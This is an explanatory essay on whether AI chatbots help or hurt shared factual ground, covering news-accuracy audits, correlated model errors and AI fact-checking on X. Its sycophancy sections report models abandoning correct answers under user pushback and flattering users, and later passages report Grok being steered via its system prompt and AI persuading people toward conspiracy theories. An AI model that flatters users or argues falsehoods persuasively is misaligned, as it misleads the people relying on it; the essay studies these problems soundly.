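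Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. Few people do ask questions like why Ukraine bombed a monastery. The result is still encouraging for those who expect AI to restore common ground, because these stories were designed to deceive. It is less encouraging for people who never chose to use AI, since they are most likely to see a summary at the top of a search page.

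### Ordinary questions about the news

The largest test of everyday questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. They took the questions from what audiences search for, such as who the Pope is and how Trump calculated his tariffs, and did not try to trick the assistants. Journalists then judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

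They found at least one significant fault in 45 per cent of the answers. That figure combines faults of very different kinds, and the assistants that did worst on one did not always do worst on another. The shares of answers with a significant fault were:

| Assistant | False or inaccurate claims (apart from quotations) | Missing or wrong sources | Too little context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 24% | 10% |
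| Copilot | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini | 14% | 72% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 15% | 10% |

Gemini had the fewest serious factual errors and by far the worst sourcing. It might have been the best choice for someone who only wanted the right answer, but almost any other assistant would have been better for showing a sceptic where the answer came from.

Many of the false claims were out of date. In late May 2025, three assistants told at least one broadcaster that Francis was still Pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. The assistants had the most trouble with fast-changing stories. Excluding sourcing faults, the journalists found significant faults in 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

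Sourcing faults included links to pages that did not exist or did not support the claim. In one answer to the Georgian broadcaster GPB, Perplexity found nothing in GPB's coverage about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge", GPB's website, he had not. A reader who trusts GPB would have believed that its journalists had investigated the claim and found it false.

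Distorted emphasis is harder to spot, because every number may be right. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. The source had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT's answer therefore implied that climate change rarely makes such events worse, when the source found that it had worsened most of the events studied. Copilot presented the White House's explanation of how it had set its tariffs as fact, though several economists had rejected that explanation.

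The study has weaknesses. Every question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and BBC/EBU suspect that this led Gemini to name broadcasters whose work it had not used. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, because they were judging how AI companies treat their journalism while asking regulators to intervene. Finally, the assistants have changed since the study. Between the BBC's first test in December 2024 and this one, the share of answers in which the BBC found a significant fault had already fallen from 51 to 37 per cent.

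Sourcing faults matter less if people don't look at the sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. A Washington University in St. Louis study cited by NPR found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine of the factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

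EBU (2025) said that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Meanwhile, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun its own regular test. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive subjects such as asylum support. The faults were often omissions, as when a chatbot presented a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

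### Why the failure rates differ

NewsGuard also runs regular audits, and these have produced some of the most alarming headlines. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. In January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), the rate for eleven chatbots was just over 28 per cent. The main results are easier to compare side by side:

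| Test | Questions about | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC/EBU, May–June 2025 | Common news topics | Any significant fault, including a bad link | 45% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 false claims in the news | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims in the news | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false stories spread by governments | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |

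BBC/EBU asked the easiest questions and found the highest failure rate because they counted the most kinds of fault as failures. Their rate falls to 20 per cent if only inaccuracies, including inaccurate quotations, are counted. NewsGuard's audits are harder than NPR's test in one respect because some of their prompts imitate a person who wants help spreading a falsehood.

The rise in false claims that NewsGuard found between 2024 and 2025 came partly from chatbots no longer declining to answer. In August 2024 they declined 31 per cent of the prompts, and a year later they answered all of them. The share they debunked must therefore have risen too, from about 51 to 65 per cent. But among the prompts they did answer, the share of false claims also rose, from about 26 to 35 per cent.

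NewsGuard attributes much of the rest to web search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the chatbots drew on unreliable sites and sometimes confused established newspapers with Russian imitations. The Decoder notes that Perplexity debunked every false claim in 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later, whereas Claude repeated 10 per cent. All of these chatbots could search the web, so how a system chooses its sources must matter a good deal.

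Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and others also found that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. An accurate answer about who shelled the monastery therefore depends partly on someone having already established the facts.

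Ruth can't tell from these rates how likely her own answer is to be wrong. Her question about crime is more like BBC/EBU's questions than NPR's, but the police figures don't change from hour to hour, and her chatbot is probably better than the free ones of 2025. The companies also fix the specific answers that testers complain about. Microsoft's search engine no longer produces summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent it, so anyone who reused those questions would find an improvement that might not extend to other questions.

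### Whether opponents get the same answer

Two people can get different answers to the same question by chance. Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies over its ten weeks, including one chatbot that stopped giving a coherent answer. Such differences don't favour either side of a dispute, and the neighbours could discover them by asking again, so they are less worrying than differences that depend on who is asking.

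Language is one reason answers differ. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe et al., 2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the responses either contained a false claim or failed to answer. In the BBC/EBU study, when Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT whether Trump was starting a trade war, the answer gave Canada and Mexico as his main targets. Perplexity's answer to VRT in Belgium gave the European Union as the main target. This example is weak evidence for BBC/EBU's claim that different users get different "facts", because the two broadcasters used different assistants and told each to rely on local sources.

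Ruth and Owen speak the same language, so sycophancy is more likely than language differences to cause trouble between them. The wording of a question can trigger it, as can what the user says next. The NPR test covered wording, and the monastery question shows that a false premise does not always produce a false answer. Persistence may be more likely than wording to trigger sycophancy. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get facts right and still lend support to conspiracy theories when the questioning is gradual or sympathetic.

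*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested how three models respond when a user disputes their answers to questions about mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers in 58 per cent of cases, going from wrong to right in 44 per cent and from right to wrong in 15 per cent. A good source is open to correction, and most of these changes were improvements. But the changes from right to wrong could leave the neighbours with different answers. If a chatbot correctly tells both Ruth and Owen that recorded crime fell, only Ruth has a reason to argue, and the chatbot may then change its answer for her. However, the models date from 2024, and medicine is seldom a partisan subject.

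Memory could have the same effect without any argument. Many chatbots now store information about their users between conversations. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested how models responded with and without that context. Stored user profiles produced the largest increases in agreement, about 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models moved closer to a user's political views only when they could correctly infer those views from the conversations.

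That study looked at personal advice and explanations of political topics, where a chatbot can shape its answer to please the user more easily than when it reports a number from a table. A chatbot that has inferred that Owen distrusts alarm about crime may still give him the right total. It seems more likely to leave out the car thefts, and accuracy tests catch omissions like this least often.

Companies try to limit sycophancy, since it can embarrass them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also said that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory generally did this. Training on users' ratings fits well with Brady and Finkel's worry about commercial incentives. The quick withdrawal fits the optimists'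 reply that customers will not put up with a bad product, at least when the flattery is obvious.

### Who can change the answer for everyone

While sycophancy alters answers for individual users, the company that runs a chatbot can alter them for everyone, most simply by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The best-documented cases involve Grok, made by xAI (now SpaceXAI).

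In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it. In May 2025 Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

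The company gave a different explanation for Grok's praise of Hitler that July, blaming outdated code that had run for 16 hours and led Grok to echo posts by X users, including extremist ones. The same month, users noticed that the newest version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. xAI said that nobody had told Grok to do this, and that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so searched for its maker's.

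If these explanations are true, the causes were two employees acting without permission, a technical fault and a model's own inference, and the owner didn't order a falsehood in any of the cases. Outsiders can't confirm the explanations, but they matter less to Ruth and Owen than how easy the changes were. One person with access could alter what millions of people heard without needing an editor or printer to cooperate.

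Since 2023 China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot app declines to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A government can also influence foreign companies' chatbots by shaping the text they are trained on. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to state control of Chinese-language media, and found the same pattern for other countries with little press freedom.

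Russia cannot control the press abroad, but pro-Kremlin networks can publish a great deal, and at least one now uses AI to write more. An analysis in Lawfare argues that falsehoods AI systems absorb and repeat are a greater threat than falsehoods people create with AI. The NPR results suggest that the danger is real but limited so far. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded, as one would expect if those sources mislead it, but chatbots as a group rejected most of the stories.

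Users can look for steering by putting the same question to a chatbot from another company or country, or by asking it in a second language. They can also read the system prompt if the company publishes it, though the prompt won't show what the company changed through training. These checks work best on clumsy changes. People noticed the South African case because Grok brought up the subject in unrelated conversations. Slanted answers given only to people who asked about South Africa would have been much harder to notice.

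Testers who ask a chatbot the same questions every day, as Full Fact does, can tell better than any user when an answer changes although the facts have not, because they have a dated record of its earlier answers. They can do this only for the questions on their list, and a company that knows the list could change other answers but not those.

### What the tests imply for the three views

The accuracy tests support the optimists on outright falsehoods. Someone who asks a leading chatbot about a false story will usually get a correction, and is more likely to see some challenge to the story than someone who uses a search engine. The sourcing results support those who expect erosion. Gemini's record in 2025, if it were typical, would make it hard to deny their premise that AI intermediaries hide the sources, but most answers from the other three assistants had no serious sourcing fault.

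Research on sycophancy and memory also supports the case for erosion, though it gives stronger evidence that answers differ in emphasis than that they differ on plain facts. The Grok cases weaken the optimists' argument most. That argument relies on a few companies giving everyone much the same answer, but when there are fewer companies, a change at one of them can reach more people.

Sceptics can point to a less noticed result of the NPR test, in which AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely the same rates as ordinary search results. They can also object that all of these tests measure what chatbots write, so a correction that Owen reads and dismisses would count as a success.

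## What agreement between AI systems is worth as evidence

Someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes may put the same question to a second one and feel surer if the answers match. Some people also trust a single chatbot more when its answers are consistent. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), some participants who saw ten answers to one question took consistency among them as a sign of accuracy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), some people said they grew more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

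In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed statements with three AI agents in a group chat. On factual statements, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them from the start, and slowest when only one did. But all three agents were GPT-4o, so the three opinions came from the same model. Some participants suspected that the agents were coordinating, and held their original view more firmly.

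People also overcount human sources. In four experiments, *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019) found that participants were as confident in a conclusion when every report came from one original source as when the reports came from several independent ones. Follow-up research suggests that this happens partly because people don't notice the difference. According to RealKM's *Research explores how we choose what to believe*, people gave more weight to a true consensus once they understood that the pollsters behind it had gathered their evidence separately.

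### Five sources or one

Goldman's argument about followers and gurus rests on Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that a claim is true after new evidence arrives:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose Ruth thinks a claim about burglaries is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are even. She asks a chatbot that affirms true claims of this kind 90 per cent of the time and false ones 30 per cent of the time. If it affirms this one, she should multiply the odds by 90/30, or 3, which makes them 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

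Four more chatbots, each as good as the first, also say yes. Ruth sees the same five yeses whether these four make their mistakes independently or copy the first. If their mistakes are independent, she should multiply the odds by 3 for each extra yes, which brings them to 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6 per cent. If the four copy the first, they add no evidence, and the odds stay at 3 to 1.

Goldman describes two ways a source can avoid repeating another's mistake. It may have separate evidence, as a second eyewitness would, or it may start from the other's reasons but test them against objections the other never considered.

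So Ruth should count the chatbots' sources rather than the chatbots. One chatbot that cites both the police table and the household survey gives her two sources, while five that cite only the police table give her little more than one, unless some of them could have caught a mistake in the table.

Some philosophers think Goldman's principle undervalues copying. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett discusses an objection by Jennifer Lackey, using the example of a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' answers. Beth and Chad give the same answer and Anna gives a different one, but Chad copied Beth. If he first made sure that Beth was good at logic, his copying is some evidence that she is. In *When experts disagree*, Coady also denies that Goldman's principle holds in general.

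Barnett's test is whether the agreement was predictable. Chad's agreement with Beth gives the cheat some evidence if Chad might have rejected Beth's answer, but none if the cheat was already certain he would write whatever Beth wrote. By this test, a chatbot that picks a reliable newspaper over an imitation of it adds a little evidence, because it might have rejected the newspaper's page.

Barnett also imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, and one woman who judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time. If everyone applies their method correctly and the millions disagree with the woman, an onlooker should think either answer equally likely, because the millions are all using one method. The same applies when a chatbot gives millions of users the same answer. Owen has learned only one system's answer, however many of those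 users he meets.

### Sources that share some of their mistakes

Different chatbots are neither perfect copies of one another nor fully independent. Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation, r. It is 0 if one source's mistakes are no guide to another's, and 1 if the two always make mistakes on the same questions. If every pair among n sources has correlation r, then

effective number of sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

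Five sources with a correlation of r = 0.6 count as 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5, independent sources. When there are more independent sources, the share that are right varies less from question to question, because their mistakes partly cancel out. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that correlation makes the variance of this share 1 + (n − 1)r times as large for n sources. The effective number is the number of independent sources that would give the same variance, which is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r). It can never exceed 1/r, so at r = 0.6 even a thousand chatbots count as fewer than 1.7.

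The formula assumes that the sources are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. It also describes how much an average varies, not how likely a unanimous answer is to be true. Ruth therefore needs to know how the correlation arises, and can't just multiply the odds by 3 one and a half times.

Suppose that on 60 per cent of questions the five chatbots all rely on one web page, which is as reliable as a single chatbot, and on the rest they work independently. This gives r = 0.6. They will all affirm a true claim about 78 per cent of the time and a false one about 18 per cent of the time, so their agreement multiplies the odds by 4.3:

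| How the five chatbots are related | Odds after five yeses | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Same page on 60% of questions | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
| Copies of one source | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The middle case is much closer to copying than to independence. Five independent chatbots would almost never all affirm a false claim, so nearly every unanimous mistake comes from the shared page.

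Too little disagreement between AI systems can be a sign that they are not independent. Five independent chatbots, each right 90 per cent of the time, would all agree on only about 59 per cent of yes-or-no questions. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with 20 such advisers the majority would almost never be wrong, yet at least two would dissent about 61 per cent of the time. They call a shortage of disagreement a "dissent deficit". Easy questions can also cause one, so researchers must account for difficulty before they attribute it to dependence.

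### How often models make the same mistakes

Two good models will agree on many questions because both are right, which is no sign of copying, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

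More accurate models had more of their mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies. So as AI improves, each chatbot may become a better source, but checking its answers against a second chatbot may become less useful.

Research on newer models supports this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them. If their mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. Some of these mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on pairs where at least four in five annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent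 to only 2.7 independent models.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers to a prompt. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. The table compares these three with other panels, including some made up of small models that anyone can download:

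| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven companies (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Six leading and five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel had the highest effective number, but the three leading models were right slightly more often. Independent sources are of limited use if they are often wrong. A user who wants the right answer should start with the best model available, but shouldn't become much more confident when two similar models agree with it.

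A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. It also found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

These tests offered only a few possible answers, which makes it easier for models to agree on a wrong one. When there are many possible wrong answers, mistakes may scatter. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the most common answer can then be correct even if each model is right less than half the time and their errors are substantially correlated. If two chatbots both tell Ruth that the city had 4,317 burglaries, they are unlikely to have arrived at the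 same wrong number independently, so either the number is right or they got it from the same source.

### Similar wording and similar ideas

Models may also resemble one another in what they mention. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared the responses of more than 70 models to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page. The average similarity in meaning between different models' responses ranged from 71 to 82 per cent. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

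Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two responses to the same request will score as fairly similar. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas passed the 80 per cent mark that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. But Jiang and colleagues had not collected human responses for comparison, and a group of strangers might also compare time to a river, as people have for centuries.

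A metaphor can't be factually wrong, so this research doesn't measure shared errors. It still matters to Ruth and Owen because answering a factual question includes choosing what to mention. If models tend to produce the same few points, two accurate chatbots may both leave out the unreported car break-ins, and comparing their answers won't reveal the omission.

### Why the mistakes coincide

Companies train their models on much of the same text, so a myth common in that text can end up in all of them. Some models also learn from other models' output, which makes them a little like the disciples of Goldman's guru. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and AI-written training material might explain the similarity they found, but the companies keep too many details secret for outsiders to be sure.

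Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, of similar size or with the same underlying design shared more mistakes. But choosing models from different companies may not reduce the overlap much. In Kohli's study, pairs from the same company were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different ones, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the panel's effective number of independent models from 2.2 to 1.9.

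Good models may make mistakes on the same questions without any copying, simply because they fail only on the hardest ones. But when Kohli allowed for difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, most of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent models remained. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among leading models barely changed on one set of questions and fell only slightly on another. They also tested whether training models on people's preferences causes the correlation. Briefly training three small models this way did not raise it, and the cause remains unknown.

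Chatbots that search the web can also share mistakes by retrieving the same page. The tests above used self-contained questions, so they don't measure this. Mistakes from a shared page are easier to deal with than mistakes from shared training, because users can compare the links but can't look up which myths two models both learned.

The user can also be the source of the agreement. If Ruth asks five sycophantic chatbots why crime is getting worse, all five may accept her premise. They would then be repeating Ruth's own opinion, and she would be wrong to count their answers as five independent pieces of evidence for it.

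### Human sources copy too

Human sources were never fully independent either. Ten newspapers that print the same news agency report provide only one source for its facts. Experts who learned from the same textbook may share its errors, like Barnett's millions of chicken-watchers. It would be unfair to compare chatbots with fully independent witnesses, because readers never had those.

But newspapers usually print the agency's name, so a careful reader can tell that the ten reports come from one source. Rival newspapers can also gain by exposing each other's mistakes. Goldman thought that scientists' readiness to criticise one another could justify presuming they are partly independent. Chatbots from rival companies do not routinely check one another's answers, though a user can ask them to.

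Kohli's study roughly compares the models with people. Ten human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of questions, while the nine models counted as 2.2 to 2.5. The difference is substantial, but the comparison probably makes people look more independent than they are. Kohli estimated the human figure by sampling from pooled answers and treated the annotators' majority answer as correct. The annotators also had no agency report to copy.

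Ten newspapers would provide as little evidence as the three leading chatbots in Hossain and colleagues' test only if the newspapers' mistakes had a correlation of about 0.68. A correlation that high is plausible when all ten take a foreign story from one news agency, but much less plausible when each sends its own reporter to cover a local story.

### Whether society's sources have become less independent

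Even if chatbots share more mistakes with one another than newspapers do, society may not have lost any independence among its sources. If Owen used to read one newspaper and now reads it and asks a chatbot, he has gained a source. How much that helps him depends on how often the chatbot shares the newspaper's mistakes, not on how often it shares another chatbot's. Sources of different kinds can be close to independent. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the average correlation between a leading model and a small one was 0.07.

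The loss comes if chatbots replace more varied sources, or if those sources start to rely on chatbots themselves. To find out whether either is happening, researchers could collect factual questions that people once disputed but later evidence settled. They could take newspapers' and broadcasters' answers from archives, both from before chatbots became common and from recent years. For the recent questions, they would also need dated records of the answers the leading chatbots gave during the dispute with web search on, because a chatbot asked today could look up the outcome.

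They would then measure how often each pair of sources made the same mistake, and give more weight to the sources that more people used. They would also need to measure accuracy, because a society might reasonably accept more shared mistakes if there were far fewer mistakes in total.

None of the studies above makes this comparison. If chatbots' mistakes were more correlated than those of older news sources, that would show that people who switch to chatbots lose some independence between their sources. The worst result would be that newspapers' mistakes had also come to match those of chatbots. Ruth could then avoid AI, read two newspapers with different owners and politics, and still get the same chatbot mistake from both.

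## Whether political opponents accept the same AI verdict

An AI's answer can be accurate, well sourced and independent of other sources and still not settle a disagreement between Ruth and Owen, because one of them may refuse to believe it. Much of the evidence on this comes from the social media platform X, where people publicly ask AI systems to settle disputes. Anyone who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok usually answers underneath within about a minute. Everyone who opens the thread sees the same answer, so on X, Ruth and Owen would again have a single text to argue about, as they did when they read the same newspaper.

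People can accept a verdict in more than one way. Ruth may believe what an AI tells her about burglaries. She and Owen may agree on which AI to ask. Or one of them may give up a claim because the AI's verdict went against it, which would end that dispute. Experiments have measured whether people believe AI verdicts, and researchers have recorded which AI systems each side chooses. None of the studies below followed two opponents to see whether a verdict ended their dispute.

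### Who asks which bot

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, gathered every English-language fact-check request that X users sent to Grok, or to the rival bot Perplexity, between February and September 2025. The February 2026 version of the paper covers 1,671,841 requests. The latest version, from September 2026, has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*, and covers 1,555,275 requests, as Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?*. The results below come from the February version unless stated otherwise.

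According to Rand, Republicans were 59 per cent more likely to use Grok, and Democrats were 16 per cent more likely to use Perplexity. He describes this as "different political tribes, different AI referees" and calls it the first sign that AI is splitting along political lines, as other media have.

Republicans who chose Grok, however, could not count on it to take their side the way readers of a partisan newspaper usually can. Both bots rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats', and members of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans.

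If Ruth asked Perplexity about a post and Owen asked Grok, they would often get different answers. In one study, the two bots' verdicts agreed on 52.6 per cent of the posts that both checked. On 13.6 per cent, one bot called the claim true and the other called it false. On the remaining third, the verdicts differed less sharply. Wack and Warren found closer agreement when they had a Perplexity model check a sample of Grok's verdicts from early 2026. Where the model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones. Leaving out the unclear cases accounts for much of the difference between the two studies, since the bots in the earlier one also agreed about four times as often as they contradicted each other outright.

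Human fact-checkers often disagree with one another too. In the February version, which used 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 per cent, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64 per cent of the time. In the latest version, which uses 188 posts, there is almost no gap between Grok, which matched a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers, who matched one another 59.3 per cent of the time. Some of these disagreements are probably matters of degree, such as whether a post is false or only misleading. Even so, someone who loses an argument because of Grok's rating could often find a professional who would have rated the post differently.

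### Whether people believe the verdict

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports a discouraging experiment with an early chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and measured how much more often people believed the true headlines than the false ones. Fact-checks written by people widened that gap by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's had no significant effect. ChatGPT had correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones, and was unsure about most of the others. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points.

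The problem seems to have been ChatGPT's poor record on true headlines more than people's reluctance to accept fact-checks from AI. In three experiments with 3,978 people, *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) found that fact-checks still helped people tell true claims from false ones when they knew AI had been involved. Republicans do not seem to dismiss fact-checks just because they come from AI. *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation* (Hegemann) tested several kinds of fact-check on 1,450 Republicans in a simulated social media feed, and *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans engagement* (LSE USAPP blog, 2025) suggests that AI may work best on them. But that experiment measured how people interacted with misleading posts, and someone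 can decline to share a post they still believe.

In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks moved people's beliefs towards the verdict about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when told that a verdict came from Grok, but not when told that it came from Perplexity. Elon Musk's company owns Grok, and employees there have altered its instructions on political subjects, so Democrats have a reason to distrust it that doesn't apply to Perplexity.

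Grok's name always appears beside its answer on X, so the relevant result is the one obtained with the name shown. Even if neither party ignored Grok, an accurate verdict could widen the gap between them if one party responded more strongly than the other.

The most detailed test of political leaning is by He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. They built two fact-checking bots from the same OpenAI model. One searched left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect a left-leaning outlook, and the other did the same on the right. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a bot, and rated it again. In the first study, 412 people used each bot for half of the headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one bot and used it throughout. On average, trust changed as follows:

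| Headline | Bot's verdict | Study 1, both bots | Study 2, chosen bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (a mistake) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (a mistake) | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People moved towards the bot's verdict even when they thought its politics were opposed to their own. The bot's politics made a detectable difference only in the first study, and only for true headlines. When a true headline was unwelcome to someone's side and the bot seemed to belong to the other side, a correct "true" verdict raised trust less than the same verdict from a moderate bot.

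This seems encouraging for those who expect AI to restore common ground, but the second row of the table shows that a mistaken verdict lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct one raised it. Participants evidently could not tell correct verdicts from mistaken ones, although every answer was supposed to cite at least three sources.

Renault and colleagues found that Grok's name divided people, while He and colleagues found that a bot's leaning mostly did not, possibly because the bots in the second experiment had no famous owner and no history. Participants saw a list of news outlets and an answer, and had never heard a politician attack the bot or a friend defend it. The second experiment also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a bot, so some of the change may reflect participants' sense of what the researchers expected. Participants gave their second rating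 straight after the conversation, so the experiment cannot show whether the change lasted.

### Persuasion in both directions

Longer conversations can have lasting effects. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory described their evidence for it, and GPT-4 rebutted that evidence point by point. Rand reports that belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent, and that the effect lasted more than two months and extended to people with entrenched beliefs. Many psychologists had thought such people nearly impossible to persuade. But someone who began at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 would have ended at about 64, still more inclined to believe the theory than not, and would still disagree with a sceptic.

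In 2026 Costello and colleagues tested whether AI could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. It was as effective at increasing belief as at decreasing it, according to He and colleagues. Rand says that telling the AI not to lie might help. The 2024 result had suggested to many people that participants changed their minds because of facts. Perhaps they did, but an AI told to argue for a falsehood can evidently be just as persuasive. People's willingness to believe an AI is therefore useful only to the extent that the AI is accurate and its operator is honest.

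### Choosing the judge

In all of these experiments, the researchers either ensured that people would see an AI's verdict or offered them one. The study by He and colleagues required participants to exchange at least one message with a bot about every headline. When DeVerna and colleagues made ChatGPT's fact-checks optional, about half of the participants opened nearly all of them, and the rest opened only a few.

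People who can choose their fact-checker tend to pick one from their own side. In He and colleagues' second study, the menu listed outlets that each bot would consult, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, without calling either bot liberal or conservative. Among liberals, 88.8 per cent chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4 per cent of moderates. Among conservatives, 64.2 per cent chose the right-leaning bot and the rest chose the left-leaning one.

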